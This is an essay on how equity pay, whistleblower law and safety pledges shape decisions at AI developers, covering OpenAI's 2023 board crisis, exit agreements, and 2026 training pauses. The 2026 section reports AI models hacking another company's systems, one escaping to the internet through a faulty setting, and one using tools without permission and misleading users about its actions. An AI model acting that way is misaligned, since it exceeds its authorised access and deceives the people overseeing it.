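Rewarding a clean record has the same problem as rewarding a low injury rate. Suppose an executive earns $1 million for every release that causes no disaster. Accepting a 16.7% chance of disaster, the stockholder's limit in the release example, would earn the executive $833,000 on average, compared with $972,000 for accepting only a 2.8% chance. The extra caution is worth an average of $139,000 per release, but a single month's delay could easily cost the executive that much in stock.

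Paying for each completed evaluation would encourage evaluators to choose quick ones. If a developer pays $1,000 per test, an evaluator could earn $20,000 by spending 20 days on 20 simple checks for rude answers, but only $1,000 by spending them on one difficult test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Paying by the day would remove that incentive, but the bonus would then be no different from a salary.

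Rewards for reporting faults look the most useful, provided someone else confirms that the fault is real. They would have to be large for anyone who owns a lot of stock. In the earlier example, objecting to a release cost an employee $200,000 in stock, so a $25,000 reward would cover only an eighth of the loss. An evaluator paid in cash would have no such loss to cover, so even a small reward could persuade them to speak up.

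Such rewards should probably stay small anyway. Jailbreaks are easy to demonstrate, but an evaluator might spend six months studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test and still not have a clear answer. If a developer pays $25,000 for each jailbreak, most of its evaluators could soon be looking for jailbreaks.

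## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: staff equity, the board and the right to criticise

Many AI staff own stock worth far more than a $25,000 reward for reporting a fault, and OpenAI's employees have had to weigh that stock against their opinion of the company's leaders. In November 2023, nearly all of them sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him, shortly before a sale that would let many of them turn stock into cash. Six months later, the public learned that people who left OpenAI could lose stock they already owned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

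### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors did not answer to stockholders. Helen Toner, then a director, said in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show, that the board existed to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit the company that evening.

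Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, later testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours.

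OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

When the board fired Altman, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was in its final stages, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to The Loadstar. Fortune (2023) reported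 that the money had not been wired and said the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported on it, and 747 of about 770 had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted three days earlier to dismiss Altman.

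Altman returned late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted against Altman, kept his seat. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track almost at once.

### A company that can walk out

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated within five days.

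*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1994) explains how this can happen. It models an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project that nobody else can run as well. If the entrepreneur doesn't repay, the lenders can seize the machines, but no court will force the entrepreneur to work for them. Suppose the project is worth $10 million with the entrepreneur running it, and the machines would sell for $3 million. The contract may promise the lenders $8 million, but an entrepreneur who threatens to quit can bargain them down towards $3 million. Lenders who expect this lend less, so some worthwhile projects never start.

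OpenAI's nonprofit was in a similar position. It controlled the models, the code and the brand, but it couldn't force employees to keep working there. The table shows a simple model of bargaining between a board and its staff. The $86 billion is OpenAI's valuation in the tender offer, and the other figures are invented. In the model, each side gets what it would have if they separated, plus half of the gain from staying together.

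| Billions of dollars | Staff have poor offers elsewhere | Staff can move to Microsoft together |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company if staff stay | $86 | $86 |
| Value of what the board keeps if they leave | $20 | $20 |
| Value of what staff could build elsewhere | $10 | $50 |
| Gain from staying together | $56 | $16 |
| Board's share | $48 | $28 |
| Staff's share | $38 | $58 |

The board's legal rights are the same in both columns. Microsoft's offer alone moves $20 billion of value from the board to the staff.

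Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could take on OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. He said he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or going to Google, according to Courthouse News. A subsidiary could keep whole teams together, which is worth more than hiring the same people one at a time. Microsoft also had leverage because it supplied the computers OpenAI depended on. Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to a separate article in Fortune (2023). California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so staff contracts couldn't prevent anyone from starting at a rival the next day.

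The table measures everything in money, but the board's job was to protect a mission. The staff's letter claimed the directors had said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with that mission, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. If closing OpenAI had stopped or slowed the work, the board could have had a strong bargaining position, because a party that can accept a breakdown in talks is hard to threaten. But Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, which left the board without a good outside option, because the same people would have carried on the same research under Altman at an ordinary company where the nonprofit had no say.

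The directors also came under personal pressure. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### Money, loyalty and fear

The staff may not have meant to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft. Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees, and several called it a bluff, according to Wccftech. Most didn't want to work there, and some said they had felt pressure to sign. The board could not have known this at the time, and ignoring the threat would have put the whole company at risk.

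The employees who signed had a strong financial reason to do so. According to Business Insider figures reported by Best of AI, a site that summarises news articles, a typical package was a salary of at least $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years. Someone halfway through such a grant would have vested equity originally valued at $1 million. If they had received the grant when OpenAI was worth $29 billion, that equity would be worth about $3 million at the tender offer price, but it might be worth nothing if the company collapsed.

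Microsoft had verbally agreed to match what OpenAI's staff earned, but some of them doubted that it would. If staff had fully believed the promise, they would have had little financial reason to care whether Altman came back or they followed him to Microsoft. Their doubts made his return a much safer outcome for anyone with stock, which fits the claim that they were bluffing.

Toner mentions the tender offer in her own explanation but gives it no special weight. She says employees heard early on that they could only choose between Altman's immediate return with a board he had chosen and the destruction of OpenAI. By her account, some were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team, cared about the work or didn't want to lose their job. She adds that many were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute,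 but the reports of pressure to sign give this claim some support.

Employees also had reasons to distrust the board that were unrelated to money. The directors had told almost nobody in advance, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. They then gave the staff very little explanation. The letter said their conduct had shown that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and an employee with no stock could reasonably have agreed.

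The number of signatures is also less informative than it looks. When 100 people have signed, the next person to sign takes a real risk, since the board may win. Once 600 have signed, another name hardly affects the result, but not signing could be awkward for an employee if Altman returns. The last 100 signatures are therefore weak evidence of what those people wanted.

Only about 23 people didn't sign, too few to separate the motives by checking whether employees with nothing to sell signed less often than those with millions at stake. The stock probably mattered most because it gave nearly everyone the same interest at the same moment, with a deadline a few weeks away. But it seems unlikely to explain the revolt by itself. Sutskever held stock both when he voted to dismiss Altman and when he changed his mind. He testified in 2026 that he had raised his concerns about Altman because he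 feared OpenAI could be "destroyed," according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*.

### Staff who want what stockholders want

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the stock a larger role. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed unusual structures to protect their boards from control by profit-seeking stockholders, but then gave large stakes in future profits to employees and suppliers, who have much more power than stockholders because the company can't operate without them. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

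It borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers stockholders 10% more than the market price for a clean company that it intends to make dirty. Someone with $100,000 of stock gains $10,000 by selling. They might be willing to pay $1 million to prevent the pollution, but if there is only a one in 10,000 chance that their shares decide the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just $100 to them. So they sell, as does everybody else, and boards that fear such a bid make the company dirty themselves.

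An OpenAI employee deciding whether to sign the letter faced a similar calculation. Even someone who thought the board was right could expect their signature to make no difference to the mission, while the tender offer could be worth millions to them.

The argument is persuasive about the incentive, but November 2023 is weaker evidence for it than it appears. According to the chapter, employees who receive only a salary prefer a stable company, because a failed gamble could cost them their job. That week, the board's decision threatened OpenAI's stability, so staff on salaries alone would also have had good reason to sign the staff letter. A better test would be a case where the cautious choice also kept the company stable, such as delaying a profitable release by six months, and staff with equity still opposed it. The chapter is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI.

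Later events fit the idea of drift, although they don't show that staff equity caused it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced. OpenAI later dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for very capable AI. She left because she saw no other role there where she could do that work.

One remedy the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It suggests that an outside referee, rather than the board, should judge the results, since the board may drift too. It also notes that shares that vest after three years can't reflect a harm that appears after ten.

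Its other suggestion is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay staff in cash. In one version, lenders accept a low interest rate but receive stock if the founders abandon the mission. If that stock amounted to 20% of the company, an employee with a $3 million stake would lose $600,000 and have a reason to object to the change. But OpenAI's stock pay came to $6 billion in 2025, and few investors would lend that much every year at a low rate for the sake of a mission.

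### The price of criticising OpenAI

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing staff a release in which they gave up legal claims against the company and promised never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all of their vested equity. The terms also forbade staff to mention the promise. From outside, those who disagreed with Altman after his return had seemed free to leave and say so.

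The threat was possible because OpenAI's employees held "profit participation units," contractual rights to a share of future profits, and the contracts gave the company unusual power over the units. Documents that Piper published a few days later show that OpenAI told a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep vested units. The company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which were almost the only way to turn the units into cash.

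Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The equity was pay for work he had already done, and the New York Times reported that it was the vast majority of what he owned.

OpenAI backed down within days of the first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. It released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity, but Vox published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel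 it.

While it lasted, the arrangement was a cheap way for OpenAI to buy silence, because it paid for it with something the employee already had. The price of refusing also rose automatically with the company's value. A stake worth $2 million when OpenAI was worth $86 billion would be worth about $23 million at $1 trillion, the valuation that OpenAI hopes to exceed when it lists its shares, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. (This ignores any new stock that OpenAI issues in between, which would make the stake smaller.)

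Keeping the contracts secret made the damage worse. Suppose 30 people leave a developer in a year, ten of them have seen something alarming, and six of those ten would speak publicly if they were free to. If a contract silences five of those six, outsiders see one critic and 29 people who seem content. Because they don't know about the contract, they will probably conclude that the critic is eccentric.

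The agreements also complicate the case for clawbacks. A company that wants to cancel the stock of someone who approved a dangerous release needs a power much like the one OpenAI held over Kokotajlo. Employees can trust that power only if the contract defines the grounds for cancellation narrowly and someone outside management decides whether they apply.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." OpenAI had not withdrawn these agreements, which are different from promises not to criticise. A former employee could now say that the company was reckless, but might still break a contract by describing the test result that convinced them.

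### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their stock vests, so he left with none.

If he had a grant like the one in the earlier example, worth $6 million over four years, he would have received $750,000 by staying another two months. Without a vesting cliff, he would have left with $500,000 after four months. A cliff therefore makes an early resignation on principle both more expensive and more convincing. Coxon made the second point himself, saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

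He lost his Anthropic stock because he left before completing six months, and he would have lost it whatever his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo, by contrast, stood to lose equity he had already earned at OpenAI unless he agreed not to criticise the company.

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and still owned equity there, so a sceptic could question his motives, since bad publicity for Anthropic might help its main rival. But he said that neither company was acting responsibly, and that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." If OpenAI still enforced its old exit terms, a former employee who had signed them could have risked losing all their vested equity by writing that.

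His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that Anthropic had already cut corners on safety. Although he called the company irresponsible for joining the race, he said he hadn't seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, was more critical when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but gave no specific reason for leaving.

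Two senior employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

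Holding a developer's stock doesn't stop people from warning that AI is dangerous. They risk less by doing so than it may seem, because Anthropic's leaders say much the same thing in public and the company's valuation has kept rising. They would risk far more by revealing that their own employer had hidden a failed test. Since 2024, the only public cases to test a contract at Anthropic or OpenAI in that way have been the disputed dismissals at OpenAI over contact with outside evaluators.

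### Who speaks up, and at what cost

Economists have studied this harder kind of disclosure at ordinary companies. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016), examines American companies that had published false accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

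An employee with options can lose a lot if fraud is exposed. Suppose falsely reported profits have pushed a share price up to $30. Options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 would bring in $100,000 if exercised now. If someone exposes the fraud and the price falls to $18, exercising them would bring in nothing, while ordinary shares worth $100,000 before the fall would still be worth $60,000.

The study can't prove that the companies granted options to keep people quiet. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay its staff, and staff who are getting rich may have fewer grievances. Either way, the finding suggests that broad stock ownership can weaken one of the main ways misconduct comes to light. It also casts some doubt on the study by Chen and colleagues, who found fewer work injuries at companies that gave options to ordinary staff, because some of those employees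 might have become less willing to report an injury.

Exposing false accounts always hurts stockholders, because the share price depended on the lie. A warning that an AI model endangers people outside the company hurts stockholders only if customers, courts or regulators react. Owning stock should therefore discourage employees less from giving such a warning than from reporting fraud, unless the government is likely to respond by halting a release.

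People also stay silent because they fear losing their job. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) measured this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, using unemployment benefits, which differ between American states and change at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less harmful, and employees made more complaints to the government about unsafe workplaces when their state paid more. This agrees with Boone and van Ours's finding that workers report fewer accidents when unemployment is high, and it comes closer to isolating the cost of retaliation.

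Unemployment benefits are worth a few hundred dollars a week, so they would not influence many AI researchers. A comparable protection for them would be keeping some of their unvested stock after dismissal. In the earlier example, a one in five chance of losing $3 million gave an objection an expected cost of $600,000. If that $3 million is stock vesting at $1 million a year, a rule that gave dismissed whistleblowers another year of vesting would cut the expected cost to $400,000. Lawmakers estimating what protection is worth to these researchers therefore need to count stock as well as wages.

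### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Kokotajlo and the other signatories objected that many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking any law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly answers them. An AI developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Employees can also report violations of the act itself. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.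 OpenAI had voluntarily set up an anonymous hotline in 2024.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include most risk evaluators but probably not a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists, the public or private evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, regardless of the access a developer has given those evaluators.

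Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who tell the government about a suspected crime or breach of regulations. Federal securities law bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects from a case in which penalties exceed $1 million. A $50 million penalty could therefore bring an employee at least $5 million, which is more than many employees would lose in stock. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous can't get this reward unless the company has also misled its investors.

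Even under a good law, it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections were unrelated. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 helps somewhat, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

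A federal law would reach developers outside California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let outsiders steal a company's technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

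Congress might also weaken existing protection. In June 2026, two members of the House published a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Whether it would override SB 53's protections for employees could depend on whether a court sees them as regulating AI models or employment. If it did override them, and Grassley's bill had not passed by then, risk evaluators in California would be left with the older laws that Kokotajlo found of little use.

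## Promises to fund safety work or to pause, and what companies did in 2026

Some people take safety jobs at AI developers because of what the company has promised, but whistleblower laws don't require the company to keep those promises. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling advanced AI, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its pledge within a year, and Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026. But later in 2026, both companies halted some of their training, and OpenAI cancelled a major release.

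### Why a sensible promise can be hard to keep

A company can have good reason to make a promise and then good reason to break it when it falls due. Economists call this a commitment problem. Staff who expect the company to break the promise won't rely on it, so the company may gain little from making it, even if the promise is sincere.

A signed contract doesn't always help, because both sides may later want to change it. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied what happens when they can do so after the work is done but before anyone knows how it turned out. Suppose a developer promises an engineer $400,000 if a safety system still works after two years. A careful engineer has an 80% chance of earning the bonus, and a careless one has a 40% chance. Once the system is built, the bonus can no longer affect how careful the engineer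 is and only exposes them to luck. A careful engineer who dislikes risk might trade the bonus, worth $320,000 on average, for a guaranteed $300,000. The company would save $20,000 on average, so both sides would want the change.

The company can't see which engineers were careful, and a careless engineer would also accept the $300,000. An engineer who expects the offer therefore has no reason to take care. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that no contract can then guarantee the extra care, and that at best the agent takes it some of the time.

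Safety promises are even easier to undo. If a company has promised to pause, but its stockholders and staff would all get richer by carrying on, nobody with a say has a financial reason to object to breaking the promise.

Most safety promises aren't contracts anyway. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), modelled informal promises that people keep only for the sake of future dealings. In the simplest version, a company keeps its word if

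C ≤ V/r.

Keeping a promise makes financial sense for a company if the yearly value of being trusted is at least what it would save by breaking the promise, multiplied by the yearly rate at which it discounts future money. If breaking the promise would save $1 billion and the discount rate is 10%, trust has to be worth at least $100 million a year. A company that fears losing a race may care much less about later years. If its discount rate is 30%, trust has to be worth at least $300 million a year.

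Baker and colleagues also found that the temptation to break a promise depends on who owns the assets. A developer that owns all its computers can promise some to its safety team and later refuse to share them, but it would find it harder to take back computers it had already given to a separate research institute.

### Staff who work for a mission

Trust can let a company pay its employees less. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled employees who care about their organisation's mission. In their model, an employer needs smaller bonuses to get good work from employees who share its mission. If a researcher could earn $1 million elsewhere but accepts $800,000 because of the mission, an employer that abandons the mission has to pay another $200,000 or lose the researcher.

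OpenAI started out like this. Its early programmers took significant pay cuts after Sam Altman told recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*. These employees could also restrain the company. Its executives once discussed getting governments to compete to fund OpenAI, and gave up the idea after several employees talked about quitting. One insider who was appalled by the plan thought that Altman worried more about losing staff than about starting a war between great powers. (Greg Brockman says he wasn't serious about it.)

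### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the chips, and time on them, used to train and run models. The New Yorker valued the pledge at potentially more than $1 billion.

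OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, just after both leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

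The New Yorker reported that the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said most of it came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

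These figures are hard to compare with the pledge because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's percentage seems to be a share of everything the company had while the team existed. The pledge also had no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. At 5% a year, a team with 1% to 2% of the total would have been on schedule if OpenAI's compute had grown between two and a half and five times. OpenAI had also said it expected other teams to contribute, so their work might count towards the pledge.

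It still seems very unlikely that OpenAI was keeping its commitment. Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the July 2023 amount and found it far too small, and an executive who expected to deliver later would be unlikely to have called the commitment unrealistic. But the wording was so vague that staff couldn't name a date on which OpenAI had broken it.

Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool." If it persuaded each of the team's 25 members to work for $200,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, it saved OpenAI $5 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth $50 million, far less than $1 billion of computing power. If all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in late 2023 had done the same, the company would have saved $154 million a year, worth about $1.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would therefore keep such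 a promise only if breaking it would make people well outside the safety team leave or demand more pay.

The team seems to have relied instead on Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. He never returned to work after helping to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and five of the sources said the shortage got worse after that, although another said it had existed from the start.

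Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Resignations like these make a broken promise more damaging to a company, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next broken promise. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, Altman said only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

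### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, based the safeguards a model would need on the dangerous abilities it might have. In a passage PC Gamer quoted, the company said this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with new promises that depend on its competitors. These apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

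| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
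| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row is implied by what the first two leave out, and it describes the race that many people in the field fear. Anthropic decides for itself which row applies and admits it will often lack the information to be sure, and its staff will have a financial reason to believe that a careless rival is close.

Anthropic still has to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, and it publicly grades itself on safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. It shares the full risk reports with most of its staff, who can at least see whether the company is doing what it said. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, kept a section on competitors.

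Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the difficulty of knowing when a model has become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high. It had hoped that governments would act once models reached such thresholds, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible." According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was also a reason.

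Its central argument is that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's has a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 12.7% if both go ahead and 10% if Anthropic pauses. So the pause lowers the overall risk unless it raises the rival's risk by more than 2.7 percentage points, perhaps because Anthropic can no longer do safety research that the rival would have copied.

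Nobody knows how large that effect is, and the opposite could happen. In the AI race experiment described earlier, players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. If real developers also copy each other's caution, a visible pause could lead the rival to take less risk.

The old promise had another weakness. When a pause is automatic, an evaluator who owns stock can lose more by declaring a model dangerous. Removing the automatic pause reduces the evaluator's financial risk in answering honestly, but it also means that a finding of danger has less effect.

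According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and it made this change openly, before it reached the later thresholds. But the people who had relied on the promise had no vote on the change. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, both sides have to agree to a new contract, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy needed only the approval of the company's board, in consultation with its trustees.

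### The training pauses of 2026

If people who own stock always push ahead with development, the dropped promises are expected, but what companies did in the second half of 2026 is surprising.

In August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after it found security risks in Astra, its next model, as Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. Earlier that summer, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post published at the end of August, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

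OpenAI paused again in September, suspending the training and testing of its most powerful models after an internal model exploited a faulty setting and briefly got limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access during training. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports give 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 29 days by the first date or 11 by the second.

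That month OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests of safety and honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, but it sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's standard for staying within its authorised limits, as Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports.

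Jain gave the reasons for the cancellation, but OpenAI presented it as a decision by the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes such decisions. At Anthropic, the officer in charge of the scaling policy must approve decisions to develop or release a model where the policy applies. None of these rules gives the final decision to anyone outside the company.

### What the pauses cost

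Neither company has given a figure for what its pauses cost. OpenAI hopes to be worth more than $1 trillion when it lists its shares. At a value of $1 trillion, a delay that cut that value by 1% would cost stockholders $10 billion. Some employees each sold $30 million of stock in 2025, and one who still held another $30 million would lose $300,000.

OpenAI seems to have lost some ground. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Writing about Anthropic's draft prospectus that autumn, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of Astra, which suggests the loss may be temporary. Origo reports that OpenAI can train the shelved model further and build later ones from it, so most of the money already spent on it wasn't wasted.

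Anthropic could easily afford to pause for a few weeks. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures reported by thezvi. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so its savings would cover two to three years of payments if it earned nothing. It would still earn money from its existing models during a pause in training, but they would gradually lose customers to newer ones.

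This difference between a short delay and a long one can explain why a company would break a promise to pause and then pause anyway. Suppose a release would add $10 billion to a company worth $1 trillion if it went well, but a scandal would cost it $250 billion. If the choice is between releasing the model and never releasing it, stockholders should accept the release as long as

10(1 − p) − 250p > 0, so p < 10/260 = 3.8%.

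Now suppose the company can fix the model in three months and still make $8 billion. Releasing it immediately is better only if

10(1 − p) − 250p > 8, so p < 2/260 = 0.8%.

A purely selfish stockholder would therefore wait three months because of a 1% chance of scandal, but would refuse to give up the model or to sign a promise that might require doing so.

### Caution, reputation, regulation or the stock market

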